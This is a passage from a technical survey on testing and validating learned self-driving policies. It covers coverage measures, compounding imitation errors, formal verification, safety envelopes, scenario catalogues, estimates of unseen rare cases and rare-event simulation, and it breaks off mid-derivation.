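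*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) tests these methods on driving, using recorded human drives from a Waymo dataset to judge a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Over drives of up to 80 decisions, two standard methods based on products of ratios gave unstable estimates in every configuration, while the method based on visits remained usable. That method worked better when the researchers added a few simulated drives, chosen to reach states and actions that are common under the policy but rare in the recordings. With 1,000 recorded drives, adding ten simulated ones cut the typical error by about a third.

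Their measure of the mismatch is a useful definition of coverage for this purpose:

Ψ = Σ d(s, u)² / q(s, u)

The sum runs over all pairs of state and action, d is the share of time the new policy spends in a pair, and q is that pair's share of the data. If d and q match everywhere, Ψ is 1. Suppose the policy spends 10% of its time braking late near cones, but this makes up only 0.1% of the data. That pair alone contributes 0.1²/0.001 = 10. The limit on the squared error is proportional to Ψ divided by the number of drives, so the developer needs about eleven times as much data for the same guarantee as when d and q match.

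If q is zero for a pair that the policy uses, Ψ is infinite. More recordings of the same driver then don't help, because they will never include that pair. In a toy maze, increasing the recorded runs from 100 to 500 reduced the mean squared error only from 8.8 to 5.7, while adding five well-chosen runs to the first 100 reduced it to 0.085.

### How small errors grow during a drive

Letting the policy drive for itself solves the problem of missing actions, but the length of the test then matters because the policy's early errors determine which situations it meets later.

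*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst case for a policy that imitates an expert. If the policy picks the wrong action in a share e of the situations the expert meets, its total penalty over a drive of T steps can exceed the expert's by an amount of order T²e, where each wrong step adds a penalty of at most 1.

Suppose the chance of a mistake at each step is e = 0.001 and a ten-second drive has T = 100 steps. If mistakes don't affect later steps, the expected number of wrong steps per drive is 0.1. In the worst case, the first mistake puts the car somewhere the expert never went, such as beside the third cone in a closed lane, and the policy gets every later step wrong. A mistake at step 1 then leads to 100 wrong steps, and one at step 2 leads to 99. The expected total is 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5 wrong steps, 50 times as many as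 before. The formula T²e gives a slightly looser limit of 10. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the expected number of wrong steps if mistakes are isolated, but roughly quadruples it if they compound. A developer who tests in ten-second clips and scales the results up to a whole trip could therefore be far too optimistic.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developer trains a first policy on the expert's drives and lets it drive. The expert then labels every situation the policy got into with the action the expert would have taken. The developer adds these labeled situations to the data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. The training data gradually come to include the situations that the policy's mistakes produce.

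For a policy trained this way, the limit on extra wrong steps is roughly uTe. The error rate e is now measured in situations the policy itself meets, and u is the most wrong steps that one mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover with three wrong steps, the example gives 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3 wrong steps instead of 5 or 10. If the mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. So DAgger helps with a late merge that the car can still correct, but not with one where it hits the first cone. The limit also assumes that the network can learn what the expert does in the situations the policy gets into, and that an expert is available to label them.

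The driver-assistance company comma.ai has measured the effect in driving. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) compares a policy trained on recorded human driving with two trained on their own driving in simulators built from real recordings. The first policy predicted held-out human trajectories slightly better than the others. But when all three had to drive in a separate simulator, starting a little off their normal lane position, the first settled into the lane in only 5 of 24 tests, while the other two passed all 24. The tests covered only steering on simple roads, so they show that practice at recovering from small errors works but provide little evidence about driving in traffic.

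Later theory has revised the quadratic result in both directions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation can do much better than T² suggests. They train the policy with log loss, a standard score that penalises it for giving low probability to what the expert did. The chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a drive is at most of order log|Π|/n, regardless of the drive's length, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded drives. A departure can lead to mistakes on at most T steps, so the expected number of mistakes grows at most in proportion to T. The result requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, a set of candidates that includes the expert's policy, and the same network weights at every step. It doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, whose formula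 starts from a given error rate per step.

That result also depends on matching the expert exactly most of the time. A program choosing moves in a board game can do this, but steering angles are continuous, and a network never reproduces one exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small disturbance fades by itself. A car's position in its lane isn't stable in this sense, because the car won't return to the middle unless something steers it there.

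The proof uses two physical systems that look the same in the expert's demonstrations, but the corrections that keep one steady make the other unstable. A learner that has seen only the demonstrations can't tell which system it faces, so any smooth imitation of the expert goes wrong in one of them. But demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path avoid the problem, which supports the practice of adding disturbed driving to the training data. More complicated policies can also help, such as those that commit to several actions at a time.

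*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) quantifies the benefit of committing to k actions at a time. Over H steps, the worst-case growth falls from 2ᴴ to about (k + 1) raised to the power H/k. For 20 steps and k = 4, it falls from about a million to 3,125. But a car that commits to four actions reacts later when the van brakes.

These are all worst cases, so a developer can't use them to predict what a particular policy will do. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) took a more direct approach and followed individual errors in policies trained by imitation. It rarely found states where an error clearly died out. Among the states where it could measure how fast errors changed, they commonly grew. It concludes that developers should explicitly train policies to recover from errors, because ordinary imitation doesn't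 reliably teach them to.

### When a passed test carries over

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that a closed-loop test counts as a test of every state the car passes through only if the system is determinate, meaning that if it is restarted from any state along a run, it will continue as it did the first time. If a determinate system stops the car safely from 30 metres per second, the test also shows that it can stop from 27.5, since the car had to slow down through that speed.

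Researchers tested eight openly available driving systems in simulation, four modular (built from separate stages) and four end-to-end. A system is determinate if it behaves the same way from the same speeds and distances, however it reached them. None of the eight was determinate when accelerating, and only one was when braking. Apollo and Autoware, two well-known modular systems, needed 26 and 22 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when they started at that speed than when they had slowed to it from 30. In another test, the autopilot supplied with CARLA started 11 metres from a junction, accelerated, and crossed safely ahead of an approaching car. When the researchers restarted it from a point partway through that run, with the same speeds and distances, it accelerated less and collided.

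A likely explanation is that speeds and distances don't describe the whole state. A system that is already braking may have pressure in the brakes and a plan in memory, while a restarted one may have neither. If the tester could record and restore all of that, a policy without randomness would have to continue as before. So the finding partly reflects what testers record. The inference still fails, because in traffic a car can reach the same position at the same speed with a different history.

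Even if a system is determinate, passing a test is evidence only about the states along that run. To infer from a hard test that the system would pass easier ones, as with the bridge, Li and colleagues need a second property, which they call rationality. A rational system that passes a test also passes any easier one. They define the harder of two tests as the one with fewer safe ways through. When a car joins a main road, for example, the test is harder if the approaching car is closer.

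Five of the eight systems broke this rule, including all four end-to-end ones. They merged safely in a hard case but crashed in easier cases of the same kind. In the affected end-to-end tests, this happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases. One end-to-end system merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the junction. It waited when the researchers added a second car 10 metres behind the first, although the second car did not affect whether the merge was safe.

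Failures were far more common near the point where a system switches from waiting to going, the same kind of jump that makes a smoothness argument fail. At junctions with yield signs, seven of the eight systems had such failures in 47% to 72% of test cases. These results show that a developer has to check determinacy and rationality before relying on them, though the rates don't apply to commercial robotaxis because these were research systems.

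Passing a test may also give no evidence that a policy drives safely. Suppose two cars approach a merge point at the same speed, and they collide only if both are within 5 metres of it at once. If one starts more than 10 metres further from the merge point than the other, they can't collide, even if neither reacts to the other. Li and colleagues therefore count a test only if the car would fail by carrying on at its initial speed. By that standard, many miles driven without incident include no tests.

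### Proving what a network will do

Bound propagation proves results for a whole range of inputs at once, so they don't have to be extended from one situation to another. The output range it computes always contains every output those inputs can produce, but it may be much wider than necessary.

The simplest method for bounding a network's output can give too wide a range because it ignores how units vary together. Suppose a network copies its input x into two units and outputs their difference, which is always zero. If x can be anything from 0 to 1, the method bounds each unit between 0 and 1, and therefore the difference between −1 and 1. Splitting the input range into halves and treating each separately narrows the range to between −0.5 and 0.5, and sixteen equal pieces narrow it to between −1/16 and 1/16. Better methods account for some of the links between units, but the excess width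 still tends to build up from layer to layer.

*Testing Between the Test Cases* applied this better kind of method to four small networks that steer a simulated car on two CARLA roads, a highway and an urban arterial. The car had one camera and drove at a constant 20 mph, and the networks controlled only the steering. On each road, one network had trained only in clear conditions, and the other had also trained in fog, at night and in low sun.

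At points along each road, the researchers rendered one clear image and one degraded image from exactly the same camera position. They then defined every image in between as a blend:

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_degraded − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

With the density of the fog reduced to a single number, s, the method can bound how far the steering moves for every s after cutting the range of s into 16 pieces. Testing every combination of ten densities at the arterial's 133 points would take 10¹³³ drives, while the calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

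A limit on steering error has to be converted into a limit on the car's position. A constant steering error δ moves the car sideways by about v²t²δ/(2W) after t seconds, where v is the speed and W is the distance between the axles. The car had 67 centimetres to spare on each side. At 20 mph, an error of 0.84 degrees moves it that far in 1.85 seconds. The researchers chose 1.85 seconds to fit the highway laps in which cars began to leave the lane, then used the same value for the arterial.

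The calculation agreed with the driven laps in ten of the twelve combinations of network, road and bad visibility tested. In the other two, it did not certify a network that drove without leaving its lane. This result was correct in both cases, because the calculation allowed the fog or darkness to vary from point to point along the road, and some patterns that nobody drove through did push the average steering past the limit.

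Two of the ten agreements are less convincing than they look. On the arterial, the network trained in clear conditions left its lane in fog and in low sun, and it also failed certification in both. But it failed certification because of the results at intermediate strengths, s = 0.41 for fog and s = 0.60 for low sun. The laps took place at full strength, where the calculated steering error was 69% of the limit in fog and 37% in low sun. A check at full strength alone would therefore have passed the network in both conditions. *Testing Between the Test Cases* takes this as evidence that failures can go undetected between test cases. The result also shows that the limit did not account for whatever sent the car out of its lane at full strength.

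The mathematics proves a range of steering outputs for blended images from fixed camera positions, but not that the car stays in its lane. That conclusion depends on the fitted 1.85 seconds and on averaging the steering error over the whole route, which lets a pull to the left on one stretch cancel a pull to the right on another. A blended image also differs slightly from an image of thinner fog. The researchers had to leave out rain because the simulator renders it with random variation.

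Network size is another limit. The largest of the four networks had about 100,000 units. The researchers kept the networks small because larger ones take more computation to verify, and they found that making the networks deeper with the same number of units widened the bounds by a factor of 2.3 to 3.7. A network that drives in traffic using several cameras would be far harder to bound tightly.

### Proving that the car stays out of danger

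Reachability analysis tries to connect the network's output to where the car ends up. From a set of possible starting states, the analyst computes a set containing every state the car could be in a moment later, under any allowed action and disturbance. Repeating this gives a set for each moment of the next few seconds. If none of these sets includes a collision, no collision is possible in that time under the analysis's assumptions.

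With a learned policy, the analyst begins each round by bounding the network's output over the current set of states, then works out how the car would move for every output within the bound. If the bound is looser than necessary, the next set of states is larger, which makes the next bound looser still. After a few seconds, the set may include the closed lane even if the real car would never go there.

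The analysis also needs a rule that turns each state into the image the camera would record, but no equation gives the appearance of every worn cone and wet road surface. Analysts can restrict themselves to rendered images, as in the steering study, or assume that perception locates objects to within a stated error. The second option lets the analysis include a planner and real traffic, but the proof then holds only when the perception error stays within that limit.

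The analyst needs a similar assumption about other road users. Suppose the van is travelling at 45 mph and might brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. Its possible positions then spread over 4 metres after one second and 16 metres after two. If the analyst assumes it never brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared, the spread falls to 1 metre and 4 metres. If the van might also swerve, its possible positions soon fill both lanes, and staying away from vans may be the only action that can be proved safe.

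Rule-based safety envelopes deal with this by writing down what other drivers may reasonably do. The best-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. Its rule for following another vehicle sets a minimum gap:

gap = vr + ½ar² + (v + ar)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

The car behind travels at speed v and the one in front at speed w. The car behind may accelerate at a during its reaction time r, and then brakes at b or harder. The one in front never brakes harder than B. If both travel at 20 metres per second, with r = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the car behind needs a gap of about 40 metres. If worn tyres limit its braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 59 metres.

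A check based on this rule can sit between the network and the brakes, overriding the network and slowing the car whenever the gap falls below the minimum. The proof concerns only the rule and the brakes, so it holds in situations nobody has tested and still holds after the developer retrains the network. Mileage lacks this advantage because every update weakens the case for counting old miles.

Junctions need other rules. In the framework of Li and colleagues, a car may go ahead of an approaching vehicle only if it can reach the crossing point first and can then stop before hitting anything beyond it. Otherwise it must stay far enough back to stop. Li and colleagues assume that the approaching vehicle keeps to the speed limit. If the car needs three seconds to reach the crossing point and the limit is 50 kilometres per hour, the other vehicle must be at least 42 metres away. A driver doing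 70 covers 58 metres in that time, so the rule could allow the car to pull out in front of someone who would get there first. Assuming a higher speed would prevent this, but the car would then sometimes wait when it could safely go.

Like any validation layer, an envelope protects only against the dangers its rules describe, so a rule about gaps between vehicles doesn't cover an empty coned-off lane. Every rule also depends on the output of the perception system. If that system overestimates the distance to the car in front by 5 metres, the car will follow 5 metres too closely, and if it fails to detect a stopped lorry, the rule won't be applied. Guan and colleagues still list safety assurance while the car is driving among the open problems for end-to-end systems.

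The developer must therefore show how often perception fails and how often other drivers break the assumptions, which only data can establish. The developer would need three million independent encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that perception misses fewer than one stopped vehicle in a million.

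## Measuring how much of a scenario catalogue has been covered

A developer who can't test every state or prove much about the untested ones can fall back on a scenario catalogue, a list of the scenario classes the policy has to handle. The coverage testers report depends heavily on how finely the catalogue divides scenarios into classes.

### Turning a road into a list

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) sets out several levels of detail at which engineers describe scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, such as "the car approaches a lane closed by cones while a van comes up beside it". An abstract scenario puts that description in a form software can read. A logical scenario adds ranges of values, such as a speed between 25 and 65 miles per hour. A concrete scenario fixes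 every value so that a simulator or a test-track crew can run it. For example, the car is travelling at 45 miles per hour, the first cone is 200 metres ahead, and the van is 12 metres back in the middle lane.

Speed is continuous, so one logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones. Testers usually divide each feature's range into bins and count a bin as covered once a test falls inside it. Many of these features, such as weather and lighting, come from the operational design domain. Zhao and colleagues argue that one reason to doubt coverage figures is that the bins are arbitrary. If "wet" is a single bin, a test on a damp road also counts as covering a road under standing water.

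*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) offers a formal way to list and count classes of scenario using a tree. Each fork specifies how many of its branches a scene may take. A small tree for roadworks might require exactly one of three kinds of weather and allow two optional features, a van alongside and a worker on the road. The optional features can occur in four ways (neither, either one, or both), so the tree has 3 × 4 = 12 classes. Software sorts recorded drives into these classes, counts how often each one occurs and lists those that are missing. If the recordings fill 9 of the 12, coverage is 75%. Adding a fork for day or night doubles the number of classes to 24. If all the recordings were made in daytime, the same recordings then cover only 37.5%.

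### Covering every pair of features

Each added feature multiplies the number of possible combinations, so testers often settle for pairwise coverage. This requires each pair of values from two different features to appear together in at least one test.

Take four features of a lane closure with three values each. They have 3⁴ = 81 combinations. There are six ways to choose two of the features and nine pairs of values for each choice, which makes 54 pairs. A single test contains six of them, so no fewer than nine tests could cover them all. These nine do:

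| Test | Speed (mph) | Light | Surface | Van in the next lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | day | dry | behind |
| 2 | 25 | dusk | wet | ahead |
| 3 | 25 | night | icy | alongside |
| 4 | 45 | day | wet | alongside |
| 5 | 45 | dusk | icy | behind |
| 6 | 45 | night | dry | ahead |
| 7 | 65 | day | icy | ahead |
| 8 | 65 | dusk | dry | alongside |
| 9 | 65 | night | wet | behind |

The saving is much larger for longer lists. Ten features with ten values each have ten billion combinations, but 121 tests are enough to cover every pair of values from two features. The construction numbers each feature's values from 0 to 9 and adds a value 10, which repeats any one of the others. Each choice of two numbers a and b, both from 0 to 10, defines one test, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 tests. In each test, the value of feature number k is the remainder when a + kb is divided by 11. Because 11 is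 prime, each numbered value of one feature appears with each numbered value of any other feature in exactly one test.

However, a pairwise set can miss failures that require three conditions at once. A policy that fails to detect the cones only at 45 mph, at night and in the wet would pass all nine tests, because the only night test at 45 mph is on a dry road. The nine tests cover every value and every pair, but only a third of the triples and a ninth of the full combinations. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures as the coverage. Covering every triple would take 27 tests.

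The case for covering at least pairs is that failures often come from a combination of context and behaviour, and *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes pairs in its coverage score for this reason. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this from lane-keeping. The researchers trained classifiers to predict in which of 6,122 simulated drives on winding roads the car would drift out of its lane. The classifiers did best when they had both the shape of the road and data on how the car was behaving. But a tester can't choose the car's behaviour in advance, because it emerges only as the policy drives.

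### Counting situations and traffic rules

A closed-loop test can therefore differ from what the tester requested. For example, a test meant to contain a late merge won't contain one if the policy merges early. Generative simulators, which produce scenes from a description, can also produce the wrong scene. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may yield a daytime scene with only vehicles. Cui and colleagues sent 360 requests to one such simulator and got all the requested conditions in 304 cases and some of them in the other 56. They recommend reporting separately how much of the list the tester requested, how much occurred, and how much produced valid evidence after removing duplicates and simulator errors.

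Situation coverage counts what the simulated road users actually did around the car. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) uses it to compare simulated pedestrians, from ones that move at random to ones that plan how to get close to the car. Situation coverage depends less on the tester's intentions than parameter coverage does, but someone still has to decide when two situations differ enough to count separately.

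Traffic law provides a list of scenarios that the developer didn't write. Many rules have the form "if this happens, the driver must do that", and a test provides evidence about such a rule only if its condition occurs. A simulated car that drives for hours without meeting an ambulance at a junction has had no opportunity to break the rule about ambulances.

*STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that sets up these conditions deliberately. The program takes a rule written in a formal language, works out the different ways the rule's condition can arise, builds a starting scene for each, and chooses routes that should bring the vehicles into the right positions. One rule applies when the car begins to follow another vehicle too closely, meaning that it is in the same lane as the other vehicle, behind it, and too near it. Beforehand, at least one of these three facts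 must be false. That gives 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations, four of which are physically possible.

Saha and colleagues used eight rules based on Virginia's driving laws, plus a relaxed version of one of them. The conditions of these nine rules could feasibly arise in 15 ways. STADA reached 12 of the 15 with each of two learned driving systems. The best comparison method, which placed vehicles at random in the CARLA simulator, reached 5 with the same number of runs, about 80, and ten times as many vehicles in each scene. The gap is narrower if a rule counts as covered when its condition arises in at least one way. By that measure, STADA covered seven of the nine rules and random placement covered four.

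Two of STADA's three misses came more from the list or the driving system than from a lack of tests. One condition required two vehicles to reach a junction within the same twentieth of a second. When Saha and colleagues relaxed the timing, STADA met the condition with both driving systems. Another required the car to overtake in the oncoming lane, which neither system does. Because a policy that never overtakes can't break the rules for overtaking, this gap is harmless until an update changes that behaviour.

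The formal language can express 110 of the 114 applicable rules in Virginia's traffic code, so the list could be much longer. But the comparison measured only whether the conditions arose, not how often the driving systems then broke the law, so it doesn't show that the extra coverage exposed more failures. It also used only one map, in clear midday weather.

### Coverage inside the network

Software engineers have long measured which lines of a program their tests execute. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, since nearly every input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) showed that in three driving networks, ten randomly chosen inputs executed 100% of the code but activated only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons, the small units whose outputs the network combines. The paper proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons that at least one test input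 activates.

The measure was attractive for driving because it needs no catalogue of road scenes. Tian and colleagues soon used it to generate tests for driving networks by blurring or shifting camera images, according to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022). Others made the measure finer, for instance by dividing each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counting the sections reached. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists well over a dozen such variants.

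However, neuron coverage has a poor record as a guide to quality. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found no significant difference in quality between networks retrained on examples generated with the help of coverage measures and networks retrained on another kind of example. Researchers are still arguing over newer versions. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), for example, critically reviews a criterion that takes account of each layer and the distribution of its outputs.

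A likely reason is that a neuron, unlike a line of code, doesn't usually have a single role. The same neuron may respond to orange cones, sunsets and brake lights, so activating it with a sunset provides no evidence about how the policy handles cones. Images unlike anything a car will meet can also activate many neurons. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the tests have covered the situations a car will meet on the road, though a very low score may be a reason to look for missing kinds of input.

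### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

The evidence on coverage of scenes, rather than neurons, is mixed. Franco-Vivo counted a test as interesting if a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while a collision was still avoidable. When there were few pedestrians, more capable pedestrians produced more interesting tests but lower situation coverage. The lower coverage is partly an artefact, because each test ended as soon as it became interesting, leaving less time for new situations. The experiment still illustrates that a tester who maximises coverage may spend most of the time on pedestrians who stay on the pavement.

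Researchers at MIT and NVIDIA got a better result in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026). They used a stand-in that is easier to run than the real system, such as a simulator, to predict where the real system would fail. They then chose real tests that were likely to produce failures of different kinds. On driving and two other robotic tasks, this found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other methods of choosing tests. The gain comes from combining prediction with coverage, so it isn't evidence that covering a list of scenarios helps without knowing where failures are likely.

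Zhao and colleagues show mathematically why there can be no general answer. Suppose a policy has one fault, and the developer can afford 1,000 tests. One option is to spread them evenly over 100 scenario classes, ten tests each. The other is to draw situations at random in proportion to how often they occur in traffic, as ordinary driving does. Their formula gives these results for two invented faults:

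| Fault | Chance that 10 tests per class miss it | Chance that 1,000 random tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Fails half the time in a class that makes up 0.1% of driving | 0.1% | 61% |
| Fails 1% of the time in a class that makes up 20% of driving | 90% | 14% |

The catalogue is far better than random driving at finding the fault in the rare class, but far worse at finding the fault in the common class, which causes four times as many failures on the road. A developer who wants competence in every class should care most about the first row, while one who wants a low average rate of harm should care more about the second.

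### How many clean encounters each class needs

One pass in a class shows that the policy can handle that class, but not how often it fails there. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure in each class to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. The small roadworks tree with 12 classes would take 36,000 encounters, and all 81 combinations of the four features would take 243,000. A simulator can run either number, but ten billion combinations would take 30 trillion encounters.

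These encounters have to vary as real ones do, so the tester must draw speeds, gaps and surfaces at random from within the class. Repeating one concrete scenario with a deterministic policy gives no new information after the first run. Li and colleagues found that a system can pass the hardest cases and still fail easier ones, so testing only the hardest cases isn't enough.

The more classes a catalogue has, the more likely it is that at least one will pass by chance despite a failure rate at or above the limit. If a policy fails at a rate of 1 in 1,000 encounters in each of 200 classes, about ten of the classes will still pass the 3,000-encounter test. To be 95% confident that no class at or above the limit has passed, the tester needs about 8,300 failure-free encounters per class, the solution for n of 200 × (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 with p = 0.001.

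Testing a rare class of scenario this way can take hundreds of millions of miles on the road, so a developer needs to know its exposure, or how often it occurs in driving. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates exposure by tagging recorded driving with labels such as "braking" or "leading vehicle", searching for the combination of tags that defines a class, and counting encounters per hour.

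A limit of one failure in 1,000 encounters is also lax for common classes. The overall failure rate is an average of the class rates, weighted by exposure, so if every class is just under the limit, the overall rate is too. A car that meets a listed situation every five minutes could then fail every 83 hours. Human drivers have a reported crash about every 21,000 hours, at 25 miles per hour. Most failures don't end in a crash, but the 250-fold gap shows that common classes need a much stricter limit.

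Zhao and colleagues point out that full coverage of a catalogue doesn't by itself give a level of risk. It doesn't show how often the policy fails in each class of scenario or how often it encounters that class. Even a tester who has measured both has done so only for the classes in the catalogue.

### What the list leaves out

The main international standard for this problem is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers harm from a car in which nothing has broken, such as when working cameras and software fail to recognise a cone. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses the words "safe" and "unsafe" to describe the standard's predecessor, and engineers still often call the most troublesome group, hazardous scenarios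 the developer doesn't know about, "unknown unsafe".

Developers can examine a known hazardous scenario and change the system to deal with it. For unknown hazardous scenarios, the standard requires statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024). *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating this risk. Developers must also plan how to monitor cars after release, which can include checking whether the earlier risk estimate was right (*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, 2025).

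It may seem impossible to measure what nobody has seen, but a method that Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes does part of the job. Suppose a fleet records 200 roadworks and sorts them by kind. It finds 120 rows of cones, 45 concrete barriers, 20 workers with hand-held signs, 9 sets of temporary lights, and six other kinds that occur once each. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next roadworks will be of a new kind is

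f₁/n = 6/200 = 3%

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of encounters. To see why this works, remove one of the 200 records and ask whether its kind appears among the other 199. The answer is no only for the six that occurred once. So 3% of the records would have been surprises, and the next one probably has about the same chance. The fleet should expect a new kind roughly every 33 roadworks.

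*STADS* (2018), which applies this estimate to software testing, shows that it can also put an upper limit on the remaining risk. If the policy has handled every kind of roadworks it has encountered, and always handles a given kind the same way, only a new kind can cause a failure. The chance of failure at the next roadworks is then at most about 3%. The second condition is a strong assumption for a learned policy, which may handle one row of cones but not another.

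The estimate also depends on how finely the fleet sorts its records. Splitting the 120 rows of cones by weather, lighting and traffic would create more kinds that occur only once, which would raise the estimated share of unseen kinds. If every roadworks counted as its own kind, the estimate would be 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports a related quantity, the share of cases that belong to classes with fewer than five examples. With finely divided classes, this share reached about 95% both in data from wearable motion sensors and in 275 hospital admissions. Those are small samples from outside driving, but the same effect would appear in any catalogue divided finely enough.

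*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) instead examines how much data a developer needs to have probably seen every category above a chosen frequency. This is the coupon collector's problem. If 50 categories each make up one in 1,000 scenes, about 6,900 scenes give a 95% chance of seeing all 50. This figure doesn't account for rarer categories, however many there are.

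### The heavy tail and how much it matters

The safety engineer Phil Koopman thinks the rarer categories are the main obstacle. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argued that a heavy tail of surprises could prevent any developer who only drives until something fails, fixes it and repeats the process from succeeding.

In an invented example, a test fleet meets an average of one surprise per 10,000 miles in each of two cities. The first city has ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100,000 miles. After a million miles there, the fleet has almost certainly met all ten, and the developer can fix them. The second city has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. After a million miles there, the fleet has met about 100 surprises, nearly all of different kinds, and fixing every one would prevent only 0.1% of future surprises. Even after a billion miles,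 about 37% of the kinds remain unseen.

The Good-Turing estimate can distinguish the two cities. After a million miles, the first has almost no kinds of surprise that have occurred only once, while the second has about 100, so the estimate correctly predicts a new surprise every 10,000 miles there. A developer can therefore check whether fixing failures one by one is working, without knowing what the remaining surprises are.

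Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, adds that a scene can be surprising without containing anything unusual. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a road worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. A catalogue with entries for "stop sign" and "pedestrian" would count either scene as covering the pair. The relevant difference is whether the pole is fixed in the ground, and someone has to think of that before it can be added to the catalogue.

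Koopman accepts that developers don't have to find every rare case, only enough of them to make the remaining risk tolerable, but he thinks that is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all. Robotaxi companies use remote staff to help with unfamiliar scenes. This works only if the car detects that it needs help, and Koopman warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in such scenes.

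The opposing view is that a vast number of unseen classes may carry little total risk. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that the areas in ISO 21448 represent numbers of scenarios, not the risk they pose. In a similar case from ordinary software, Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of those faults would hardly improve reliability.

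For a driving policy, this argument depends on how often a surprise leads to harm. Human drivers cause 0.77 reported injuries per million miles. In the second city, if one surprise in 1,000 leads to an injury, surprises add 0.1 injuries per million miles, or 13% of the human rate. If one surprise in 50 leads to an injury, surprises add 2 injuries per million miles, more than two and a half times the human rate. A policy that slows down when it meets something strange could be at the low end of that range, and an overconfident one at the high end.

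A fleet can estimate how often a first encounter with a new kind of situation leads to an injury. About 3,000 such encounters without an injury would show that the rate is below one in 1,000. In the second city, that would take about 30 million miles of driving, which is feasible for a large fleet. The result would support a promise about average harm, but not a promise of competence in every kind of situation, because the policy could still fail every time in some of the 97,000 kinds that the fleet had not yet met.

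## Simulation that seeks out rare failures

A simulator can run a listed scenario class millions of times, but a good policy fails so rarely that almost all of those runs add nothing. If the policy fails in one lane closure in a million, a tester who simulates a million closures drawn at random from normal traffic will see one failure on average, and has a 37% chance of seeing none.

Dangerous events are so improbable that most available data contain little information about them, a problem Liu and Feng (2022) named the curse of rarity in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Random sampling avoids the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in combinations as a scene gains features, but dangerous events remain just as rare in the sample.

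With a failure rate of p, N random runs produce about Np failures, and as with road deaths, the relative error is about 1/√(Np). To bring it down to ε, the tester needs

N = 1/(pε²)

runs. For a one-in-a-million failure and an error of 10%, that is 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.01), or 100 million runs, of which about 100 end in failure. This makes 10% the standard error. To be 95% confident of landing within 10%, the tester needs 384 million.

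At 20 seconds per run, ten thousand simulators would finish 384 million runs in about nine days. A large company could afford that once, but it would have to repeat the work for every scenario class and every software update. Testing for a one-in-a-billion failure would take the same simulators 24 years.

### Sampling danger more often and correcting for it

Importance sampling, which helps developers judge a new policy from old recordings, can also greatly reduce the number of simulated runs needed. In simulation, the tester keeps the policy the same and changes the traffic around it.

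Let x stand for everything the simulator decides at random in one run, such as the van's speed and when it brakes. Let p(x) be the probability of x in normal traffic, and let F(x) be 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

μ = Σ p(x) F(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by some other probability q(x) changes nothing:

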